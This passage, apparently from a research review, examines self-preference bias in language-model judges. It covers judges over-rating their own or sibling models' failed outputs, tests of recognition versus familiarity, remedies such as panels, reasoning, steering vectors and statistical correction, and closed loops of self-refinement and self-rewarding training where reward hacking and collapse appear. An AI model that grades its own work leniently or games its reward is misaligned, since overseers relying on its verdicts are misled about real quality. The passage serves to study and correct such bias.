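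At least one newer test found no self-preference. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles. They sent summaries back for revision until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. Before this step, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and afterwards it won 57%. gpt-oss-120b was the only model that both wrote and judged summaries, and it did not favour its own more than the other three judges did.

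This null result covers only one model, and two of the three other judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, also come from OpenAI. If those two favoured gpt-oss-120b's summaries because they came from the same family, the comparison would hide an equal preference in gpt-oss-120b itself. The summaries were also very similar, which left the judges little basis for preferring one. The result is still a useful warning, because the same model over-rated its own failed code six times as often as it over-rated failed code from unrelated models.

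### Whether recognition or familiarity carries the effect

If a judge favours text because it recognises the text as its own, it should favour a sibling model's text much less. In the newer studies, judges often favour both about equally. On the code tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.71 for itself and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had ratios of 20.15 for itself and 11.91 for gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b model over-rated GPT-5's failures more than its own, with a ratio of 8.95 against 5.97.

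The medical study points the same way. Judges placed answers from their own family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average can't separate family preference from self-preference, because it mixes the two. But it can be combined with the figure of 1.22 for self-preference. Write $o$ for the average bonus a judge gives its own answer and $s$ for the bonus it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from the other three families:

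$$\frac{o+s}{2}=1.27,\qquad o-\frac{s}{7}=1.22$$

The second equation accounts for the sibling being one of the seven outside judges. If both published averages weight the judges equally, the solution is $o\approx 1.39$ and $s\approx 1.16$. A sibling's answer therefore got more than 80% of the bonus that a judge gave its own. This is hard to explain by self-recognition, unless judges mistake their siblings' text for their own. Shared style, mistakes and ideas about good medical advice all fit better.

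Pombal and colleagues tested recognition more directly with the nine open models, but not with GPT-5 or Claude. They asked each judge whether it had written each output, then calculated ratios separately for the outputs it labeled as its own and for the rest.

| Benchmark | Own outputs it recognised | Own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
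| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, the judges over-rated only the programs they claimed as their own. This is the best recent evidence for the recognition view, but the claims may not reflect recognition. Davidson and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to claim whichever answer they consider best, so a judge that wrongly believes a program is correct may also be more likely to claim it. That mistaken belief would then cause both the claim and the over-rating. On IFEval, the two ratios are too close to tell apart.

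The researchers also grouped outputs by how familiar they were to each judge, measured by perplexity. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the ratio should fall to 1 when a judge's own outputs are compared with equally familiar ones. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on code, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval.

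However, a quarter of all outputs is a wide band, and the judge's own text may still have been the most familiar within it. The other three quarters contain hardly any of the judges' own outputs, so they can't show which explanation is right. On HealthBench and IFEval, almost no self-preference remained at matched familiarity for recognition to explain, but most of these nine judges showed little on those benchmarks even before matching.

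Output length is a third possible explanation. On code, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the judges' shortest outputs to 5.32 for their longest, and on HealthBench it rose from 0.96 to 1.10, possibly because longer outputs are harder to check. But in the medical study, models favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, while in the simulated consultations they favoured longer ones more. Length affects verdicts in all these tasks, but it does not consistently explain self-preference because the direction of the effect varies.

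In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, where the models wrote nothing themselves, average self-preference was close to zero. The judges scored their own sets 0.13 points lower on originality, although this result did not hold up in a less restrictive analysis. In the medical study, where the models wrote full answers, all eight judges favoured themselves. The contrast suggests that wording and reasoning account for much of the effect, but the two studies also differ in their judges, task and measure. The recognition and familiarity explanations both depend on wording, so the contrast can't be used to distinguish between them.

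Awuni and colleagues, who found that familiarity accounts for much of family preference, say a proper test would change how predictable a text is to the judge while keeping its quality the same. To test recognition as well, researchers would need to do this with both the judge's own text and other models' text, and ask the judge in a separate conversation who wrote each one. Familiarity would be the cause if the verdicts followed predictability whoever the author was, and recognition would be the cause if, at equal predictability, they followed the judge's answers about authorship. With open models, researchers could also alter the internal signal for authorship that Ackerman and Panickssery found in Llama 3, and check whether the judge's ratings of quality change.

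### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of nearly equal answers from 100 everyday AlpacaEval tasks, and the models differed even in the direction of their bias. Eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. The table shows eight of the models that could reliably tell a clearly better answer from a worse one. The bias is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer in both presentation orders, minus the baseline from pairs of answers by other models. The last column is in percentage points and comes from unrounded figures.

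| Judge | Correct on clear pairs | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 85% | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
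| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Thirteen of the 20 models were right on at least 80% of the clear pairs. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8 points, and three were in between. Neither a model's accuracy on clear pairs nor the quality of its own answers predicted its bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer than DeepSeek-V3-0324 and about as good at judging clear pairs, but far more biased.

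So being able to judge well doesn't make a model impartial, but these data can't show whether better judges tend to be fairer. The 13 models scored between 81% and 87% on only 100 pairs each, so chance could explain all the differences between them. Some of the low scores are also suspect. Kimi K2 Thinking, a strong reasoning model, was right on only 51% of clear pairs. It may have struggled with the prompt, which required a single letter as the answer.

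The bias figures may also reflect a judge's taste. The baseline's definition suggests that it corrects only for position bias, although Yang and colleagues say that it removes general preferences for a certain style or length. Every pair of answers by other models appears in the baseline twice, with each answer taking a turn as the target. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times, whatever its taste, so the baseline comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes the style it writes in will therefore seem to favour itself, and one that prefers a different style will seem biased against itself. This is one possible reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's large negative figure.

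In the rubric data, GPT-5 is the most accurate judge of code, but it also has the largest gap between how often it passes its own failed answers and how often it passes those of other models. Still, it passed only 38% of its own failures, while the much less accurate Llama 4 Maverick passed 78%. Roytburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in older Qwen models, where larger judges made fewer errors but a larger share of those errors were in their own favour.

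Giving a judge more time to reason has a similar effect. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high reasoning effort, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. For GPT-5, the ratio was between 1.48 and 1.71 at low, medium and high effort, with wide intervals. Claude didn't necessarily pass more of its own failures, because the ratio can also rise when a judge becomes stricter with other models faster than with itself.

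The medical study included a stronger and a weaker model from each family. The stronger model was more biased in three families: GPT-5.6 (Sol compared with Terra), Claude (Opus 5 compared with Sonnet 5) and Qwen (Qwen3.5 122B compared with Qwen3.8 27B). In Google's family, the weaker model was more biased. Awuni and colleagues found a family preference of 6.7 points for their large judges and 4.6 for their small ones, but the small judges' preference was 6.6 points when the researchers reran them at higher numerical precision on a third of the prompts. These results don't suggest that bias disappears as models become more capable, or show that it increases steadily.

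A fair test would use several sizes of model from one family and give each size problems at the limit of its ability, so that they all give similar numbers of wrong answers. Each model would then judge its own wrong answers alongside wrong answers from unrelated models that it finds equally hard to assess. Researchers should report the difference between the judge's error rates on the two sets in percentage points, since a ratio grows automatically as the judge becomes more accurate on other models' answers.

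### How these results fit with the control-response study

Roytburg and colleagues found that about 90% of measured self-preference disappears when another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's own. The rubric data of Pombal and colleagues contain both this pattern and the seemingly contradictory one found for GPT-5 and the medical judges. To calculate what share of a judge's leniency towards itself it would show to any model, one can divide the rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures by the rate at which it passes its own.

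| Benchmark and judges | Average share that is ordinary leniency |
|---|---|
| IFEval, all 12 judges | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench, the eight Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges | 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, the four OpenAI and Anthropic judges | 34% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 alone | 5% |

This is a cruder control than replacing an answer on the same question, so it is partly luck that the first figure is close to 90%. But it shows that the average depends on which judges and tasks a study includes. The control-response study mainly used older open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The rubric data also suggest that most apparent self-preference in similar families is ordinary error, but that most of it is not when GPT-5 judges code.

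The studies also count different things. Roytburg and colleagues looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. The medical study counts every change of rank, including changes in the order of two good answers, where a judge's taste can affect the ranking most. It also counts a judge's preference for its own style as bias, whereas a control response from a similar chat model cancels out part of that preference.

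Differences between models can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because the same model gets different results in different studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 13 percentage points more lenient toward its own failed code, showed no significant self-preference on HealthBench as measured by the ratio, and picked its own answers unusually rarely in the equal-quality pairs. A result from one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how a judge will behave on another.

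These studies also leave out some models now in use, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. The strongest judges in the medical study are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Popov's test of filenames covered the later GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but only for grading how well documents were written. Ansari and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard of self-preference in medical judging and plan to keep updating it as new models appear.

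## Ways to reduce the bias, and how well they work

Each remedy for self-preference depends on the bias having a particular cause. Rewording answers to hide who wrote them, for instance, can work only if judges respond to their own wording, but the preference grew in the paraphrasing experiment described earlier. The remedies below instead change the judge, the question it is asked, or how researchers use its verdicts.

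### Choosing another judge or another format

Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend testing possible judges on the task itself and having each question judged by the model that best solves that kind of question. This assumes that harmful votes come mainly from judging error. A stronger model also has fewer chances to favour its own wrong answers because it writes fewer of them. In Pombal and colleagues' code tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed itself on 128 of 5,685 tests, which would add about 2 percentage points to its score. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 1,629, which would add almost 29. But the best solver is often one of the models under test, and GPT-5 was also the most biased judge on code.

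Yang and colleagues would choose judges by measuring how neutral they are. Of their 20 models, only three (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B) were both close to neutral and accurate on pairs where one answer was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results differed greatly from one task to another, which suggests that an evaluator would have to repeat this check for every new task.

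The judging format also affects the bias. Pombal and colleagues had their nine open judges assess the same IFEval outputs in several formats, and pairwise comparison produced significantly more self-preference than rubric scoring or direct scoring. Rubric scoring was no better than direct scoring, and showing the judge one criterion at a time was slightly worse than showing them all together. The researchers suggest that a judge recognises its own answer more easily next to another model's, though a familiar style might also stand out more in a direct comparison. Changing the format is easy but not enough on its own, because GPT-5's large bias on code appeared under rubric scoring.

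### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. The panel agreed better with human judgements than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own outputs and cost less than a seventh as much. This method doesn't depend on any one explanation of self-preference being correct, but it relies on the panel's members having different biases and errors.

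Suppose five judges grade outputs that have failed a criterion, and the majority decides. The table shows how often a single judge and the panel would wrongly pass them.

| Situation | One judge | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge errs independently | 10% | 0.9% |
| One judge marks its own failures leniently, the other four err independently at 10% | 40% | 2.3% |
| Half of each judge's errors are common to all five | 10% | 5.1% |

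The lenient judge in the second row has little influence, because its vote decides the result only when the other four judges split evenly. The gap between its own failures and other models' failures shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 1.5. The ratio falls only from 4 to 2.7, so a panel can remove most of the harm and still have a high ratio.

In the third row, all five judges make the same mistake on 5% of the failed outputs. Voting can't correct these cases because no judge votes against the mistake. The panel reduces only the independent errors, so its error rate stays above 5% however many such judges are added.

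Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of the largest judge from each of five model families. For each judge, the ratios below compare how often the judge or the panel over-rated that judge's outputs with how often it over-rated outputs from unrelated models.

| Panel member | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, panel | Code, judging alone | Code, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
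| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The ratio fell significantly on code for every member except Qwen3 235B, but no single change on IFEval was statistically significant. GPT-5's code still got more than four times as many undeserved passes as code from other families, though some of this advantage could come from its mistakes being harder to spot. Gemma 3 27B's ratio is probably the result of mistakes that were easier to spot rather than prejudice by the panel, since 32% of its failed tests were on the programs that judges found hardest, against 65% for GPT-5. Pombal and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5's remaining advantage to errors that judges from different companies share, which also limit what another company's model can add to a panel.

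It is less clear how to choose a panel's members. Pombal and colleagues compared all 2,497 possible panels of two to six of their judges and concluded that including accurate judges reduces the bias most. Their published regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the members' average self-preference when they judge alone, not the bias of the panel's vote. The regression also associates higher accuracy with more self-preference.

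Many evaluators average scores instead of taking a vote. Averaging across five judges reduces any one judge's bonus to a fifth, so the 4.6-point bonus that GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench would become about 0.9. Leaving out the judge that wrote the output removes this bonus completely. But each model is then scored by a slightly different panel, so evaluators also have to correct for differences in strictness between panels.

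Disagreement within a panel of judges can also help identify unreliable criteria. When Pombal and colleagues removed the IFEval criteria on which their 12 judges agreed least, average self-preference fell. Removing these criteria works if judges favour themselves mostly where a criterion is unclear or hard to check. It doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share, because those cause no disagreement. It also changes what the benchmark measures, and the discarded criteria may be the ones that best separate strong models.

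### Reasoning before the verdict

If judges vote for their own wrong answers because they decide too quickly, working through the question first should help. Chen, Wei and colleagues had five Llama and Qwen models judge answers twice, first with an immediate verdict and then after reasoning step by step. They also tested five DeepSeek models that were built on matching Llama and Qwen models and trained to reason at length. The table shows the average harmful rate across the five models in each setting.

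| Benchmark | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Long-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 11% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the harmful rate for every judge on every benchmark. But a judge that reasons well rejects more wrong answers no matter which model wrote them, so these figures don't show that favouritism fell. The last column is also hard to compare with the others, because the long-reasoning models wrote different answers and got different questions wrong.

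Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with control responses. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge voted for its own wrong answer than for another model's, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
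| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

Reasoning mostly reduced self-preference on MMLU and in programming, but self-preference increased on MATH500 for three of the five judges. The MATH500 result is uncertain because the figures without reasoning for the three Qwen judges come from fewer than 30 examples each. A decrease in self-preference is also not always an improvement, since Llama-3.1-8B was almost neutral on MMLU without reasoning but undervalued its own wrong answers by 12 points with reasoning.

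Roytburg and colleagues describe self-preference on MMLU as rising with reasoning, but in their results the difference between the harmful rate and the control fell for all five judges. Their description fits the harmful rate before the control is subtracted, which rose for four of the five. With reasoning, these four judges accepted their own wrong answers more often, but their acceptance of other models' wrong answers rose even more. The rise in the harmful rate also means that these results do not reproduce the drop that Chen, Wei and colleagues found on MMLU.

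Reasoning does not appear to work better in newer judges. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. Claude's self-preference rose, mostly between the default setting and low effort. Between those settings, its ratio for Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the same family, also rose from 1.10 to 1.40. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to explain themselves before choosing between equally good answers, and in some cases the bias rose slightly. When two answers are equally good, the judge has no mistake to find by reasoning and may only produce arguments for the answer it already prefers.

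### Comparing answers on separate qualities

Yang and colleagues propose a prompt that makes the judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing one. They assume that a general impression, such as a preference for a familiar layout, can sway a single overall verdict more easily than five narrow ones.

The researchers tried the prompt on LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, and report that it reduced bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 to about 9 percentage points. The average reduction for the other three was only about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5% figure. The four judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones about as well as before.

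It is doubtful that separate comparisons caused the improvement. The researchers describe a majority vote over the five qualities, but in their published prompt they ask for a final decision "based on overall quality", given as a single letter. A judge that follows these instructions never writes down the five verdicts, so it need not make them. The prompt also mentions reducing cognitive bias, which alone could have had some effect.

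The measure counts only cases in which a judge picks the same answer in both orders, so a longer prompt could also shrink the measured bias by making the judge less consistent on close pairs, without making it fairer. The researchers also tested only judges that favoured their own answers. A prompt that simply pushed judges away from their own answers would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more biased, because it already undervalued its answers in this test.

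### Changing the judge's activations

With an open model, researchers can intervene inside the judge. *Breaking the Mirror*, a 2025 paper by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, tested two ways to make steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs. One method uses the average difference between activations from examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. The other adjusts a vector step by step until the judge gives the desired verdicts. Both rely on self-preference having a fairly simple representation inside the model, like the direction Ackerman and Panickssery found for claims of authorship.

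Steering vectors reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, far more than prompting or further training on preferred verdicts did. But they had unstable effects on votes that were already right, including votes for the judge's own answer when it was better. The researchers infer that self-preference involves several directions in the model's activations, or a pattern that no single direction can capture.

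The benefit of steering can be canceled if it also removes justified votes. The invented judge in the earlier example voted for its own answer correctly 66 times and wrongly 18 times. If steering overturned 17 of the 18 wrong votes but also 17 of the 66 correct ones, the judge's accuracy would not change. Its harmful rate would still fall from 60% to 3%, so steering would appear very successful if that were the only measure used.

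Another problem is the choice of examples used to build the steering vector. In their later work with control responses, Roytburg and colleagues warn that remedies may target random judging error instead of self-preference. If a judge would have accepted a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, a vector built from that example may capture the judge's uncertainty about the question. Control responses could help researchers find examples where authorship affected the judgment. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which evaluators don't have when they use GPT-5 or Claude through a company's service.

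### Correcting the scores afterwards

Statistical correction leaves the judge as it is and adjusts its scores. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, described earlier, estimates a judge's bonus for its own outputs ($\hat\gamma_j$) and for those of its relatives ($\hat\lambda_{F(j)}$). An evaluator can subtract both:

$$\text{corrected grade}=\tilde S-\hat\gamma_j\,[\text{own output}]-\hat\lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's output}]$$

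In the simulated example, the correction removes the 0.25 bonus that the judge adds to its own outputs. It works whatever causes the bonus, but only if the bonus is the same on the new data as on the data used to estimate it.

The evidence suggests that a judge's bias often varies with the task and the opponent. GPT-5's ratio was 20 on code and about 1.5 on the other two benchmarks. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with control responses, Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference on MMLU ranged from −2.2 points against Gemma-2-2B to 24.5 against Phi-3.5-mini, though small samples probably exaggerate the spread. A new version of the judge would also need a new estimate.

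Correcting for bias with a single term for the whole model family can make a score less accurate. On HealthBench, after Pombal and colleagues adjusted for GPT-5's general strictness, GPT-5 scored its relative gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points too low and the unrelated Llama 4 Maverick 2.5 points too high. Subtracting a family bonus estimated elsewhere would have lowered gpt-oss-120b's score further.

Another approach is to have people rate a small random sample of the new outputs and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method of this kind in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. If the judge gives verdicts $J_i$ on $N$ outputs and humans give verdicts $H_i$ on $n$ of them, the estimate is:

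$$\text{estimate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-J_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average verdict, and the second is its average error in the human-rated sample. In Chatbot Arena, for example, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate of 90% over 2,238 pairs, while human voters gave it 88%. An evaluator with human votes for only 200 typical pairs would find that GPT-4 wrongly chose its own answer in about 14 of them and wrongly rejected it in about 10. The correction is (10 − 14)/200, or −2 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 90% to 88%.

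This method measures the bias on the new data, so the bias can differ from one dataset to another. The human-rated sample has to be selected at random from that data. If it includes only outputs that are easy to rate, the judge's errors on them may not match its errors on the rest. Each model also needs its own sample if the judge treats the models differently.

Adding the judge's votes can make the estimate less precise. In the GPT-4 example, the 200 human votes alone would give a win rate with a standard error of 2.3 points, while the combined estimate has one of 2.5. GPT-4 won so often that its mistakes as a judge add more noise than its extra votes remove. A refinement of the method can give the judge's votes less weight, but even the best weight would reduce the variance by only about 16%. The gain is larger in a close contest. If two models were evenly matched and the judge agreed with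 humans on 85% of pairs, adding a large number of judge votes to 200 human votes would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to about 2.7.

Both kinds of correction adjust averages, so they can fix a leaderboard without showing which individual verdicts were wrong. They therefore help little when a model is trained on each verdict. Any errors in the human ratings also carry over into the corrected results, which matters most for work that people find hard to assess.

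## Why judging one's own family is circular

The corrections described above all compare the judge with something outside it, usually human ratings. Without such a comparison, an evaluator has only the judge's verdict, which is evidence of quality only if the judge's standard is sound. An evaluation is *circular* if the judge got its standard from the process the evaluation is supposed to test. Suppose a company's models learn from their training data that two drugs are safe to take together when they are not. One model recommends the combination, and another from the same line approves the advice. The approval is almost no evidence that the combination is safe, because the advice and the approval both came from the same data.

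To calculate how much evidence is lost, suppose 20% of a model's outputs contain a certain flaw, and compare an independent judge with one that shares the model's blind spot.

| Judge | Rejects flawed outputs | Rejects sound outputs | Chance of the flaw after approval | Chance of the flaw after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Same blind spot | 10% | 1% | 19% | 71% |

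Approval by the independent judge cuts the chance of a flaw from 20% to 5%, while approval by the other judge cuts it only to 19%. A rejection from the other judge is still informative.

How circular an evaluation is depends on how the judge and the model are related. A model that judges its own output has the same training in both roles, so when judging it may repeat the mistakes it made when writing. Another model in the same family shares much of the data and many of the methods, but its developer may have removed some errors and introduced others. The evaluation is most circular when the judge's verdicts were also used to train the model, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including outputs it approves by mistake. This can happen even when the two models are from different families, and unlike preference leakage, it doesn't require the model to learn from text the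 judge wrote.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* demonstrates circularity with search systems, which rank documents by relevance. The researchers evaluated the top 60 entries to a 2024 competition using Umbrela, a model judge that grades each document's relevance. Umbrela's grades and human grades initially disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs. The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs, and to about 28% among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under Umbrela's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 under the human grades.

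Re-sorting probably made the systems more alike and therefore harder to rank. This may explain part of the extra disagreement, but not the inflated scores. Re-sorting also improved the systems according to human judgments, so Umbrela was useful for building them, but it could no longer measure them fairly once they used it.

### What an outside standard exposes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

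$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

An evaluator sees only the judge's total score, which combines the output's true quality with the judge's bias. An answer key or a set of human ratings gives a separate estimate of true quality, so the evaluator can work out the bias. Researchers have measured self-preference, a kind of circular error, in this way.

In the code tests described earlier, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures. Without the outside standard, an evaluator relying on GPT-5 would have known of only 209 failures, a rate of 3.7% instead of 5.9%. The evaluator could not have told the 128 mistaken passes from the thousands of correct ones by looking at the verdicts alone.

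Disagreement between judges can reveal some bias without an answer key. Panickssery and colleagues point out that when two models compared their own summaries with each other's, their average preferences for their own work added up to more than 1. So on some articles both models must have preferred their own summary, and they can't both have been right. But this doesn't show which model was wrong, and it can't reveal an error that both models share.

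### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Researchers have found self-preference mainly where they had an outside standard, but people most need model judges where no such standard exists. There is reason to expect the same bias there, because a judge never sees the answer key that researchers use to check it, so removing the key can't change its verdict. Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes all affect the verdict through the text and the judge's own abilities. If GPT-5 accepts a faulty program that it wrote, it would have accepted the program even if nobody had written the tests.

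This argument is sound for the same task with the key removed. But tasks without a key are usually different tasks, such as giving advice or assessing a research plan, so the argument also needs the bias to carry over from one kind of work to another. The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues allows a rough test of this, because the same 12 judges worked on three benchmarks. If self-preference were a stable trait, the judges with the highest ratios on code should also have had high ratios on the other two benchmarks. The rank correlation between the published ratios is about −0.08 for code and HealthBench, and about 0.25 for code and IFEval. Twelve judges are too few for a precise estimate, and several of the ratios are noisy, but these results don't support applying a judge's figure from one task to another. Even the direction of the bias may not carry over, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was lenient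 towards its own failed code but undervalued its own answers in Yang, Hu and colleagues' test on nearly equal answers.

The control responses used by Roytburg and colleagues removed about 90% of the measured effect, which raises a different objection. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Errors that help two models equally cancel out when the evaluator compares their answers, so only the remaining effect counts. But if the evaluator wants to know whether an answer is good at all, every undeserved approval counts, including those the judge would have given to any model. For that purpose, a judge that repeats the writer's mistake is circular even if it shows no favouritism.

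Self-preference bias may also be worse on tasks without an answer key than on the measured ones, since many of them lack a key because they are hard to check. But difficulty had no consistent effect in the code tests, where harder programs raised GPT-5's ratio but not gpt-oss-120b's.

The evidence therefore justifies a range of doubt, but not carrying over any particular figure as a correction. The average bias after controls is a few points, but some individual results are much larger. GPT-5 was 36 points more lenient towards its own failed code, and the judges of nearly equal answers ranged from 23 points against themselves to 31 points in their own favour. If a judge prefers its relative by a few points on an uncheckable task, that lead is not good evidence of higher quality. A lead of 50 points would exceed the biases measured so far and would probably reflect some real difference, provided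 nobody had trained the relative on the judge's verdicts.

### Ten rounds of self-correction

The simplest closed loop is self-refinement without training. The model rewrites its answer and keeps the new version only if it scores it higher than the old one. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this loop for up to ten rounds with six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. The tasks were translating into English from four languages, writing a text that includes about 30 given concepts, and solving mathematics problems. The researchers defined bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the outputs.

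In translation, scores ran from −25 to 0, and an automatic comparison with a reference translation stood in for the true score. To check the result, a graduate student scored 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from the start and the end of the loop:

| Model | Bias before self-correction | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

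The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and repeated the mistake in two rewrites. GPT-4's own score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 at both the start and the end.

Some of this growth would occur even with an impartial judge. A loop that keeps only higher-scoring rewrites also collects those the judge overrated by chance. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when models chose the best of several of their own translations. For Llama 2 7B, the bias of the chosen translation rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. If 32 candidates were equally good and an unbiased judge made random errors, the winner would still be overrated by about two standard deviations of those errors.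 Running the loop with an unrelated judge would show how much of the growth comes from selection alone. The study compares a model's scores with true quality, so it measures overrating rather than a preference for the model's own text.

Self-correction sometimes worked. In the writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all the concepts rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, although the model's own estimate rose faster. In the translation task, the researchers replaced the model's criticism of its own work with feedback from a scorer that could see a reference translation. Bias fell and the translations improved, which showed that the models could correct their mistakes once an outside source had located them.

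### Training on one's own verdicts

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own judgments. They first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored them, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. They did this twice. The model's agreement with human rankings of other answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, so the training had made it a slightly better judge. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and a small blind comparison by the researchers also favoured the later versions. But the answers had more than doubled in length, and the researchers could not rule out *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing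 the task better.

In later experiments, the improvement didn't last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a version of the method for four rounds, and the judge's agreement with humans went from 63.0% to 64.1%, then to 60.2% and 61.5%. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of a model trained with a model judge rose from 20.3% to 21.8% in the second round and fell to 16.9% in the third, perhaps partly because every round used the same prompts.

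Mathematics allows a cleaner test because researchers can check a model's answers against the true ones even if training doesn't use them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. With two sets of training problems, the model improved about as much as one trained on the true answers. With a third, larger set, accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's self-assigned reward jumped. After the collapse, the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

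The reward explains both phases. A majority answer is right more often than a single attempt, so at first the reward mostly reinforces correct answers. But if a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training reinforces the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. A model that gives the same answer to every problem also gets a perfect reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows how training can reach that state. Problems share the model's parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely on some problems can spread to the rest. Ding's theory predicts that a closed loop won't collapse this way if the model is already confident at the start.

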